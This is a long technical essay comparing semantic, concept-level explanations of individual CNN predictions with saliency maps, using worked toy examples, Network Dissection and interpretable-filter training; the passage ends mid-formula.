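# Semantic explanation of individual CNN predictions, compared with saliency maps

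## How a CNN reaches a score, and how saliency maps explain it

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network used mainly to process images. Given a photograph, a CNN that classifies animals computes a score for each species and predicts the one with the highest score. Researchers have worked for more than a decade on methods for explaining individual predictions. These methods usually produce a saliency map, which marks the regions or pixels of the image that mattered to the prediction. A semantic explanation instead names things a person would recognise, such as a head, a wing or stripes, and gives the amount by which each one raised or lowered the score.

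In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) made semantic explanation a research aim of its own. They wanted to be able to tell a user, about a particular photograph, that "a head filter contributes 2.32%, and a feet filter contributes 0.72%". Such percentages make sense only if a score can be split among filters. This is possible in a limited sense, though not obviously so, because a CNN is a highly non-linear function. Most of this section explains that limited sense.

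### From image to score

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced VGG-16 as one of a family of networks in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It is old, but it is a convenient example because its layers run in a simple sequence and much of the work on explanation uses it.

The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer has 64 filters. A filter (many authors write "channel") is a small block of learned weights plus a constant called the bias. Each filter in this layer has 3 by 3 weights for each of the three colours, or 27 in total. The network places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products and the bias, and writes the result into a new grid. It then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats. The finished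 grid is the filter's feature map, and each number in it is an activation. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives large activations along some vertical edges and activations near zero on a clear sky.

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows every convolution. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without some non-linear step, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear function, so extra layers would add nothing.

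The next layer's filters work on the 64 feature maps in the same way that the first layer's filters worked on the colours, so they respond to arrangements of simpler patterns. A max-pooling layer follows every two or three convolutional layers. It keeps only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the height and width of the grid. By the thirteenth and last convolutional layer, the grid is 14 by 14, there are 512 filters, and each cell depends on a large area of the original photograph. Filters this late in the network are more likely to respond to parts of objects, while those in early layers mostly respond to textures, which is why Zhang and colleagues start from the last convolutional layer.

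One more pooling step and three fully connected layers follow. In a fully connected layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a bias, and a ReLU follows each of these layers except the last. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one for each class in the ImageNet competition for which Simonyan and Zisserman built the network. Each output is the score, or logit, of its class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes.

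Explanations usually target a class's score rather than its softmax probability, since the probability can rise merely because other classes' scores fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason for using scores in a related problem, generating images typical of a class.

### Why the score is a sum

Almost every step above is a weighted sum plus a constant. The exceptions are ReLU and max-pooling, but for any one image these also behave like weighted sums. A ReLU multiplies a positive input by one and a negative input by zero, and a max-pooling cell copies one of its four inputs. Which ReLUs are on and which are off is called the network's activation pattern. As *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019) explains, it is a standard result that the whole network is a linear model when this pattern is fixed. The pattern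 normally stays the same for images close enough to the given one. A ReLU network is therefore made up of linear functions, each valid in its own region of the space of possible images.

Zhang and colleagues apply this to the stretch of network between the top convolutional layer and the score. Let x(h,w,d) be the activation at row h and column w in the feature map of filter d, after the ReLU, and let y be the score of one class. Then

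y = Σ g(h,w,d) · x(h,w,d) + b

where the sum runs over all positions and all filters. The weight g(h,w,d) is the gradient ∂y/∂x(h,w,d), the rate at which the score changes as that single activation changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, delivers all of them in one backward pass (there are 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 in VGG-16). The term b is whatever is left when one subtracts the sum from y. Each product g · x is the contribution of one activation, and adding the products over the 196 positions gives the contribution of one filter.

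A toy case shows how this behaves. Suppose the top layer has just two filters, one for heads and one for wings, with a single activation each. Above them sit two ReLU units,

p = ReLU(2·head − wing − 1) and q = ReLU(wing − head),

and the score for "bird" is 3p + 2q + 1. A standing bird gives head = 2 and wing = 1. Then p is 2, q is off, and the score is 7. The gradients are 6 for the head and −3 for the wing, so the head contributes +12, the wing −3, and b is −2. A flying bird gives head = 1 and wing = 3. Now p is off, q is 2, and the score is 5. The gradients have become −2 and 2, the head contributes −2, the wing +6, and b is 1.

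The network's weights are the same for both photographs, but different ReLUs were on, so g changed, even in sign. One therefore cannot read an explanation for a particular image off the weights alone. Zhang and colleagues define the rationale of a prediction as the set of filters or parts that are active for the image and contribute to its score. In their example, a CNN may classify a standing bird through head filters and a flying bird through wing filters.

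The term b also changed, from −2 to 1, because it depends on the image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the score of a ReLU network equals the input times its gradient, plus every bias in the network times that bias's own gradient. Biases pass through the same on-off switches as everything else, so their total varies between images. The identity holds from any layer upwards. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) works through a photograph of a gazelle to which VGG-16 gives a "gazelle" score of 23.7. The contributions at the sixth layer and the bias terms of layers seven to sixteen add up to exactly this score. Part of the score therefore comes from bias terms that belong to no filter in the chosen layer.

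It is also exact only locally. The head contributed 12 to the standing bird's score of 7, but setting the head activation to zero gives a score of 3, not −5. This is because p switches off and q switches on as the head activation falls, so a different linear function applies. A contribution describes how the network reached its score for this image, but does not necessarily predict how the score would change if something were missing.

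### Saliency maps

The oldest CNN saliency method uses the same gradient but computes it all the way back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that in a linear model the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance, and that a CNN is approximately linear near a given image. They computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel's three colour values, took the largest absolute value of the three, and displayed the result as an image. Bright pixels are those where a small change affects the score most.

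The maps tended to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues turned them into bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and got an error of 46.4%, a respectable result for a network trained only on class labels. The winner, which had location labels to train on, got 29.9%. Even so, a plain gradient map can differ a lot from a map of contributions, because a gradient measures sensitivity, while the contribution in the formula above is the gradient times the activation.

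Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stays at the top convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, start from the gradients g of the class score and average them over all positions, which leaves one weight α(d) per filter. They multiply each feature map by its weight, add the maps together, and set negative values to zero:

map(h,w) = ReLU( Σ α(d) · x(h,w,d) ), summing over filters d.

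The last step keeps only evidence for the class, since negative regions probably belong to another class in the picture. The result for VGG-16 is a coarse 14 by 14 grid, enlarged and laid over the picture as a heatmap. On ImageNet, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM had a top-1 localisation error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes from the plain gradient.

Grad-CAM and Zhang's formula use nearly the same quantities but sum them differently. Grad-CAM sums over filters, which leaves a value for every position and so produces a heatmap. Zhang's formula sums over positions, and the resulting value for each filter can then be used to explain the prediction in terms of parts such as heads and wings.

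Additive attribution is a broader family of methods. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines it as explaining an output as the sum of a base value and one value for each feature present. For an image, the features may be pixels or, more often, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The paper's own method, SHAP, uses as its base value the expected output when none of the features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. These averages are Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. With many features there are too many orders to compute, so in practice one samples or approximates.

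Integrated gradients are another way to make pixel values add up to a known total. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) developed the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to handle functions such as f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but it is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and attributes none of the rise to x. Integrated gradients instead follow a straight line from a baseline, usually an all-black image, to the actual image. Each pixel's gradient is averaged along this line and multiplied by the pixel's total change. The resulting values sum to the image's score minus the baseline's score. In the example, with a baseline of x = 0, the method attributes the full rise of 1 to x.

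These methods can share out one score quite differently. Here is the standing bird again, with both activations at zero as the baseline (where the toy score is 1):

| Way of dividing the score of 7 | Head | Wing | Left over or baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | +12 | −3 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | +8 | −2 | +1 |
| Shapley values | +6.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

The Shapley figure for the head, for instance, is the average of 9 (the rise from 1 to 10 when the head comes first) and 4 (the rise from 3 to 7 when the wing is already there). Every row adds up to 7, so the total can't be used to choose between them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that every method of this type depends on some choice of baseline, path or meaning of "absent". They argue that a study should report that choice along with the heatmap.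 The same applies to dividing a score among filters or concepts.

The gradient map, Grad-CAM, SHAP and integrated gradients are all post-hoc methods, which explain a trained network without changing it. A model that is interpretable by design, such as a shallow decision tree, is instead explained by its own structure. Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), can require changing the network, because it only works if the network averages each feature map and feeds the averages directly to the final layer. VGG-16 has no such averaging layer, so one has to rebuild and retrain it, and CAM then explains the rebuilt network rather than the original. Selvaraju and colleagues report that this change raised VGG-16's classification error by about three percentage points.

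All of these methods date from the 2010s. Today people use their descendants on transformers as well as CNNs, largely for quick inspection and debugging. Sarpong and Commey sort them into Shapley, path-based, gradient or backpropagation, perturbation and CAM-style families. They are still the default in applied work. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found that 305 used post-hoc methods, more than half of them relying on visualisations such as heatmaps. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) value a heatmap as a compact view of where the evidence lay, but say it is "not a complete explanation of a neural network".

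## What counts as a semantic explanation, and why it is harder than a saliency map

In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, a second paper from Zhang and colleagues' group, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) define the two parts of the group's aim. An explanation is semantic if it uses clear visual concepts instead of pixels or unnamed filters, and quantitative if it gives the amount each concept contributed to the score. As far as they knew, nobody had yet done both at once.

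One reason to want a semantic explanation is that high accuracy on a test set does not show that a CNN's predictions have a sound basis. The network can score well by exploiting a bias in the dataset. If an explanation names the concepts behind a prediction and those concepts conflict with common sense, it reveals a problem that the accuracy figure does not show.

### Four criteria

Neither paper lists the conditions that a semantic explanation has to meet, but four follow from what they describe:

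1. The units are things people can name. A head or a set of stripes qualifies. "Filter 212" does not, until someone has worked out what it responds to.
2. The network used these units for this prediction. A red eye can be plainly visible in a photograph, and typical of the species, without having affected the score at all.
3. Each unit has an amount for this image, with a plus or minus sign. Even an absent feature can have one. In a network that Chen and colleagues trained to rate faces, the absence of a goatee raised one face's score for "attractive".
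4. The explanation states what it leaves out.

The last condition comes from the way Chen and colleagues write the score:

score ≈ a₁·y₁ + a₂·y₂ + … + aₙ·yₙ + b

Here yᵢ is how strongly concept i is present, aᵢ is its weight for this image, and their product is the concept's contribution. The two sides are approximately equal, and Chen and colleagues treat the gap as information that the concepts cannot explain.

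This condition is easy to skip, and skipping it can mislead people badly. Readers who see only three concepts can't tell whether those concepts account for a fifth of the score or nearly all of it. The pie charts in Zhang and colleagues' own paper have this weakness because they show the absolute value of each part's contribution, rescaled so that the total is 100%. This hides which contributions were negative and how much of the score the parts leave unexplained.

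### What a heatmap leaves out

A saliency map shows how much each position in an image mattered to a prediction, but not which concept the network detected there. If the map is bright over a dog's head, the reader has to guess whether the network responded to the ear, the fur, the colour or the outline, since all of them are in the same place. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, questions whether pixels are the right unit of explanation, because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it and is only distantly related to a concept like "labrador retriever". The article proposes asking instead how much a detected feature, such as a "floppy ear", mattered to the prediction.

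A small example shows what goes missing. Suppose that one filter responds to floppy ears and another to fur, and that they fire at the same position with strengths 4 and 2. Their weights for the "labrador" score are 0.5 and 1, so each contributes 2. The heatmap shows only the total, 4. Now add a second position, where only the fur filter fires, with strength 3:

| | Ear filter | Fur filter | Sum over filters |
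|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 |
| Position 2 | 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Sum over positions | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The heatmap is the right-hand column, and the semantic explanation is the bottom row. Neither determines the other. If the ear filter had fired with strength 8 at position 1 and the fur filter had not fired there, the heatmap would still show 4 and 3, but the ear would have contributed 4 and the fur 3. Contributions of +5 and −5 at the same position would cancel, leaving the heatmap blank there even though both filters mattered. The bottom row also loses information, since it doesn't show where the ear was. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls both ways of adding up the contributions "extremely lossy".

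For VGG-16, the full table has 196 rows and 512 columns. After adding up the columns, a semantic explanation must therefore also group the filters under names that people understand.

### Labels, class-level scores and captions

A filter's label describes what the filter detects but doesn't measure how much it contributed to a prediction. Someone might label a filter "head" because the images that make it fire all show a dog's head. This does not show that the filter mattered to a given prediction, since a filter can be very active while its gradient is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues warn that their own pictures of filter activity do not show contributions, because the activations in them are not multiplied by the weights g.

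A class-level score measures a concept's influence, but over many images at once. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known example, TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether stripes influence a network's zebra score, an analyst collects pictures of striped things, and TCAV finds the direction in a layer's activation space that separates them from random pictures. For each zebra photograph, it then computes whether the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which it would.

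A score of 0.9 for stripes therefore doesn't measure how much stripes affected the prediction for any one zebra image, which may be among the 10% where they didn't raise the class score. It also uses only the sign of the effect, so a concept that barely changes the class score and one that dominates it can both get 0.9. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose a single number for a whole class, partly because explanations of two images from the same class may contradict each other.

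A fluent sentence is the most persuasive of the near misses. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that generates such sentences, for instance that a bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. This sounds like what Zhang's group was after, because it names parts and gives them as reasons.

However, the sentence comes from a separate network. A bird classifier with 84% accuracy turns the photograph into 8,192 numbers. An LSTM, a type of network that can produce text one word at a time, takes those numbers and the predicted species as input and writes the sentence. It learned from 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with five human descriptions. Training rewarded it for matching those descriptions and for writing sentences from which another network, given only the text, could identify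 the species. This text classifier was rather inaccurate. It identified the right species for 22% of new sentences written by people, possibly because a description like "a white bird with grey wings" fits many species.

This procedure doesn't check whether the classifier used the red eye. The people who wrote the descriptions were describing birds, not explaining a classification. If the classifier recognised grebes by the water around them, the LSTM could still learn to mention red eyes, because grebes have them and people write about them.

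Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "introspection" explanations, which explain how a model arrived at its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision. That is a reasonable goal, but a justification can describe the bird accurately and still be wrong about how the network classified it. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) later added a critic, a model that checks whether each phrase matches something in the image. The critic can detect when an explanation mentions a red eye that isn't in the image, but not whether the classifier used a red eye that is.

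An explanation in sentences can instead be built from the classifier's own filters. Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019) do this in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, objecting that the earlier system is essentially captioning. They link each filter to attributes such as "red crown" by checking which attributes occur in the images that activate it. For a new photograph, they weight each filter by its activation and its importance to the predicted class, then put the five highest-ranking attributes into a fixed template.

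This is much closer to what the network used, although the link between filters and attributes is loose. If a filter responds to the head in a picture, the method credits the wings in that picture equally and relies on the rest of the dataset to average out the mistake. It also produces only a ranked list, without signed amounts or a remainder.

### Why it is harder

A saliency map is made of pixels, which every image already has. People can look at a highlighted region and recognise what is in it, even if they guess wrongly why it is highlighted. Filters don't come with ready-made meanings. According to Zhang and colleagues, a filter in an ordinary CNN usually responds to a mixture of parts and textures, so no single name fits. Guo and colleagues give the example of a filter that responds to both blue heads and black heads.

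Even names that fit lose detail. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes several floppy-ear detectors in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, that seem to respond to ears with different droopiness, length and surroundings. Calling them all "floppy ear" omits these differences. Other patterns, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, have no common name, and a network may learn some that mean nothing to people.

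TCAV avoids this by starting from a list of names and looking for each of them in the network, but its explanations can then include only what is on the list. When Kim and colleagues tested the class "dumbbell", the concept "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often include an arm. An analyst who had listed only metal and round shapes would have missed it.

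There is also less agreement on how to divide the score among concepts than among pixels. Pixel methods already differ in their baselines, as the toy bird showed. Concepts, unlike pixels, also overlap, since a beak is part of a head. Suppose a score is 6 and the head and beak detectors both output 2. The score could then be divided as 3 × head, 3 × beak, or 1.5 × head plus 1.5 × beak.

A CNN's gradients change from one image to the next, so Chen and colleagues let each image have its own weights. More images therefore don't help determine the weights, because each one adds a single equation and as many unknowns as there are concepts, up to 512 in their experiments. When they trained a second network to reproduce the score from concepts, it tended to use a few of them and leave out most of the strongly active filters. They call this "bias-interpreting" and regard the problem as ill-defined,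 so they add assumptions about roughly what the weights should be.

Semantic explanations are also hard to verify because nobody knows the model's true reasoning. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) raises the same problem for saliency maps, but with those one can at least cover the highlighted region and see whether the score falls. If a semantic explanation cites a zebra's stripes, the equivalent test is to remove the stripes from the photograph and leave the zebra, and it is much less clear how to do that.

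The two papers from Zhang's group get around this by deleting the activations of all filters assigned to a part and treating the fall in the score as the part's true contribution. Zhang and colleagues use the fall as it is, while Chen and colleagues rescale the falls so that they add up to the score. The two definitions can give very different values. In the toy network, the standing bird's score was 7. Deleting the head lowers the score to 3, a fall of 4, and deleting the wing raises it to 10, a fall of −3. By the first definition, the true contributions are therefore 4 and −3. These add up to only 1, so rescaling multiplies them by 7, and the "true" contributions become 28 and −21.

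The toy case is extreme because one part counts for the class and the other against it, whereas in Chen and colleagues' animal experiments every part counted for the class. Still, both definitions are choices about what to count as true, and an explanation may do well under one and badly under the other.

### How well saliency maps work

The extra work of producing semantic explanations would be hard to justify if saliency maps already gave people what they needed. Kim and colleagues tested whether they do, using photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on them. In some training sets the word always matched the picture, and in others it was partly or wholly random, so a network could learn to rely on the picture, the word or both. To find out which, they tested each network on photographs without words. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture.

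They then recruited 50 people online and showed them saliency maps from two of the networks. Some maps came from integrated gradients, and others from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. In each of six tasks, a participant looked at four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the word had been to the network. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

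I don't think the experiment supports the conclusion that people need concepts instead of locations.

The word and the picture were in different places, so location was enough to tell them apart. But participants failed to judge how much the word and the picture each mattered from a scatter of bright pixels. The comparison with TCAV is also uneven, because participants rated only saliency maps, while the researchers compared TCAV's scores with the correct answer themselves.

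Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of them but could only guess on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

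Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave the same maps even with random weights. These maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

The result for integrated gradients is directly relevant to the third criterion. The bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had received random weights, but the correlation between the old and new signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A person looking at the brightness would see the same bird and assume that the explanation hadn't changed, even though the sign of every value had become unreliable.

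Later work makes these checks look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on specially built tasks, such as classifying images that contain several objects when only one determines the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues proved that a method can do well by being noisy, because the test rewards low similarity between two maps and noise lowers that similarity.

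They also pointed out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake should stay dark in the map whatever the weights above them are. And when they blurred image regions in order of importance to see how the prediction changed, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had ranked below both in the randomisation test. These checks can expose a map that has nothing to do with the network, but passing them is weak evidence that a map is right. Some popular methods lack even that evidence. For example, Sarpong and Commey list no randomisation result for SHAP.

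*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, provides the broadest evidence on usefulness. Of these studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Benefits appeared in 55.3% of the 47, null effects in 70.2% and harms in 29.8%. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes, and they do not reflect the size of the effects. The maps helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias or bug in the network. They rarely helped people classify images themselves, and sometimes led them to accept wrong predictions.

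Two results in the review make a better case for concepts than the test with the written words does. With saliency maps, people learned to predict which of two similar types of leaf a network would choose. They did not learn to predict its choices between two similar species of fox that it often confused, presumably because the maps looked nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. Location cannot explain why the network's answer changes if the location stays the same.

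Müller also found 25 studies that compared plain saliency maps with extended maps or other kinds of explanation, and the plain maps did worse in 76% of them. This figure probably overstates the advantage of the alternatives, because in about half of the publications in the review, the researchers ran the user study to evaluate their own technical innovation.

### What is new about the semantic approach

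Chen and colleagues describe earlier explanations, including SHAP, as qualitative. This is hard to accept, since SHAP and integrated gradients both give signed amounts with a known total. Zhang and colleagues are more careful, and note that what they call a contribution is what others call "importance" or "attribution". What is new is that the amounts belong to heads and wings instead of pixels or patches, though *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which came out at about the same time, also computes a contribution for each filter in the same way.

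Semantic explanations can be post-hoc. Chen and colleagues leave the explained network unchanged and train a second one to divide up its score, so their method is as post-hoc as Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues, however, add a convolutional layer and retrain the network before summarising its contributions in a decision tree. Their method is therefore open to the same objection as CAM, that it explains the modified network rather than the original.

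Chen and colleagues use Grad-CAM heatmaps as evidence that their explanations are correct. This can't establish much because, as the labrador example shows, many different divisions among filters produce the same heatmap, so agreement with it doesn't single out the right one. At best, a heatmap can show that an explanation is wrong, for example when it attributes the prediction to the legs but nothing near the legs mattered.

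Changing the unit also leaves open which question the explanation should answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that people seldom want to know only "why husky?" and often mean "why husky and not shih-tzu?" or "why a dog?". Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Dividing the husky score alone among the filters doesn't answer the comparative question, but dividing the difference between the husky and shih-tzu scores can. This means subtracting each filter's contribution to "shih-tzu" from its contribution to "husky".

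Some recent methods keep both the locations and the names of concepts. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) gives each named concept its own map. In the labrador example, the ear and the fur would each keep a full column of the table. Vision-language tools propose phrases for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model finds the matching regions in images. ConEx computes a concept direction from those regions and uses it to map the concept in a new photograph. It then combines this map with layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that passes the score back through the network, distributing it at each layer. Finally, it blanks out the concept's region and uses the relative drop in the predicted probability as the concept's weight.

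ConEx does well on nameable units, and its weights are signed and specific to one image. But the weights don't divide the prediction among the concepts. Suppose blanking out a bird's head cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, and blanking out only the beak cuts it to 0.45. The two concepts get weights of 67% and 50%, which add up to 117%.

ConEx also does not report how much of the score its concepts leave unexplained. This matters because the method keeps concepts that occur often in images of the class and that together cover the object. Imagine a network that recognises huskies mainly by the snow around them. Snow is not part of a husky, so it is unlikely to be among the concepts, and the user would see small weights for blue eyes and pointed ears with no indication that most of the score came from something else. The network would still be using the snow. Elisha and colleagues suggest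 that explanations based on human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations such as background artefacts, but in this case they could reduce it only in the explanation.

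## Finding units inside the network that carry a nameable meaning

In the labrador example, the table's columns were already named "ear filter" and "fur filter". The real table for VGG-16 has 512 unnamed columns, so someone has to find out what each filter responds to. Researchers can label the filters a network already has, train the network so that each filter responds to a single part, or replace filters with directions, which are weighted combinations of filters.

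### Labelling existing filters

*Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, automated the labelling. It tests how well each filter outlines different visual concepts in images, then labels the filter with the concept it outlines best.

This requires pictures in which people have already outlined things. Bau and colleagues merged five datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure for one filter is as follows:

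1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the filter's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the filter's activations exceed. On a 14 by 14 map, this is about one position per image on average.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, add up the area where this region overlaps the concept's outline, over all images, and divide it by the total area that either of them covers. The ratio is called intersection over union, or IoU.
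5. Give the filter the label of the concept with the highest IoU, as long as it is above 0.04.

If a filter's regions cover 1,000 pixels in total, the dogs cover 3,000, and the overlap is 500, the IoU for "dog" is 500/3,500, or 0.14.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. When the filter's region and the concept have equal areas, an overlap of 8% is enough to pass. Even good detectors score far below 1. In ResNet-152, a much deeper CNN than VGG-16, the best train detector had an IoU of 0.293 and the best house detector 0.142. Scores are low partly because a filter can respond to only a small patch of each object. Very different filters can also have the same IoU. A filter whose region lies entirely on dogs but covers only a tenth of their area scores 0.1, and so does one whose region is as large as all the dogs together but 82% of it lies elsewhere.

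Bau and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the labels. They used AlexNet, an older and smaller CNN, trained to recognise scenes. Its last convolutional layer has 256 filters. Raters accepted a description written by other people for 194 of them. For these 194 filters, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the human descriptions on a second check. So about 138 of the 256 filters (54%) had an automatic label that people found accurate. The same calculation for the first layer gives only about 21 of 96 filters.

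*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, breaks these figures down by type. Of the 194 filters, 114 detected objects and only 16 detected parts, which is unsurprising in a network trained on scenes. Raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object filters but 39% of those for texture filters. Some disagreements would matter in an explanation. People described one filter as a window detector, while the algorithm labelled it "chequered". A user would probably trust a network that recognises buildings by their windows more than one that relies on a chequered pattern.

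Zhou and colleagues also used the labels to explain individual predictions. They trained a linear classifier on the summed activations of each filter, so a filter's contribution is its weight times its summed activation. They then ranked the filters by contribution and used the labels of the top ones as the explanation. For one photograph correctly classified as "gardening", these labels were person, arm, plate and potted plant. The classifier mistook another gardening photograph for "cutting vegetables", and the explanation suggested that this was because a table detector had fired on the ground.

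However, a filter's label describes only the strongest 0.5% of its activations, while its contribution to a score adds up all of them. Zhou and colleagues found that one filter best matched horses and another best matched paintings at the usual threshold, but both best matched the colour brown at a looser one. If many weak activations make up most of the "horse" filter's contribution, the explanation may attribute to horses a contribution that came mostly from the colour brown.

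### Whether filters are the right units

Labels for half the filters would mean little if random combinations of filters matched concepts equally well, as earlier research had suggested. To test this, Bau and colleagues rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each filter with a random mixture of all 256 without losing information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

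The rotation did not make the network less accurate, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou and colleagues checked this by retraining the upper layers of an AlexNet, whose accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it. So although training tends to line concepts up with individual filters, the network can classify well without this alignment.

The choice of units also changes how a score is divided. In the toy network, the standing bird's head contributed +12 and its wing −3. Rotating these two filters by 45 degrees replaces them with one unit for heads plus wings and another for wings minus heads. The same formula gives each new unit a contribution of +4.5, so the total is still 9 but the negative contribution has disappeared. Even when a score is divided correctly, how meaningful the division is depends on how meaningful the units are.

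### Why one filter responds to several things

Many filters respond to more than one thing even without a rotation. Bau and colleagues found a filter in GoogLeNet that fires on both horses and dogs, and another that fires on white ellipsoids and jets. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes filters that respond to both the head and the tail of an animal.

One reason filters mix different parts is that ordinary training rewards only correct final scores. A filter that responds to both heads and tails doesn't make those scores worse if later layers can use other filters to tell the two apart.

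Mixing can also let a layer represent more concepts than it has filters, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer has two filters and must represent wheels, fur and petals. Wheels could activate the first filter, fur the second, and petals both. If wheels and fur rarely appear in the same place, the next layer can distinguish all three concepts, but the first filter now responds to both wheels and petals. Consistent with this, Bau and colleagues found many more distinct concepts when they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 filters, at similar accuracy. Widening it further to 2,048 added few more. However, they had also replaced the layers above, so the extra width may not fully explain the increase.

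In other cases, the filter may respond to one property that has no common name. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object-recognition network to recognise scenes, a filter that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. It may have responded to something like white, shaggy texture all along. Of the layer's 256 filters, 139 kept their labels. For 109 of the 117 that changed, the old and new concepts were similar in shape, texture, colour or type of object. Because labels can change in this way, anyone who fine-tunes a network has to label its filters again.

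Zhang and Zhu's "explanatory graph" separates mixed meanings after training by splitting each filter into several part patterns. It also records which patterns occur together and how they lie relative to each other. The graph condenses tens of millions of activations into tens of thousands of nodes, which is still far too many to name by hand. With three annotated examples of a part, the nodes located that part in new images with about a third less error than the next-best method.

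### Training each filter to detect one part

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, add a filter loss to the training objective to stop filters from responding to a mixture of patterns. The loss pushes each filter in the top convolutional layers towards a single part of a single category. It needs no part annotations, and nobody chooses which part a filter will detect.

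The loss compares a filter's feature map with a set of templates. If the map has n rows and n columns, there are n² templates for the part being present, one centred on each position, and one more for the part being absent. The value of a positive template at row h and column w is

T(h,w) = τ · max(1 − β·s/n, −1)

where s is the number of steps from (h,w) to the template's centre, counted along rows and columns. The constant τ is small and positive, and β is about 4. On a 14 by 14 map, the template is positive up to three steps from its centre, negative beyond that, and at its minimum of −τ from seven steps outwards. The template for absence is −τ everywhere.

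To measure how well a feature map x fits a template, one multiplies them cell by cell and adds up the products. A map with a single activation of 10 gets 10τ from the template centred on it. If the same activation is split into two peaks of 5 at opposite corners, the template at either corner gives 5τ − 5τ = 0. The fit is then turned into a probability:

p(x|T) = exp( Σ x(h,w) · T(h,w) ) / Z

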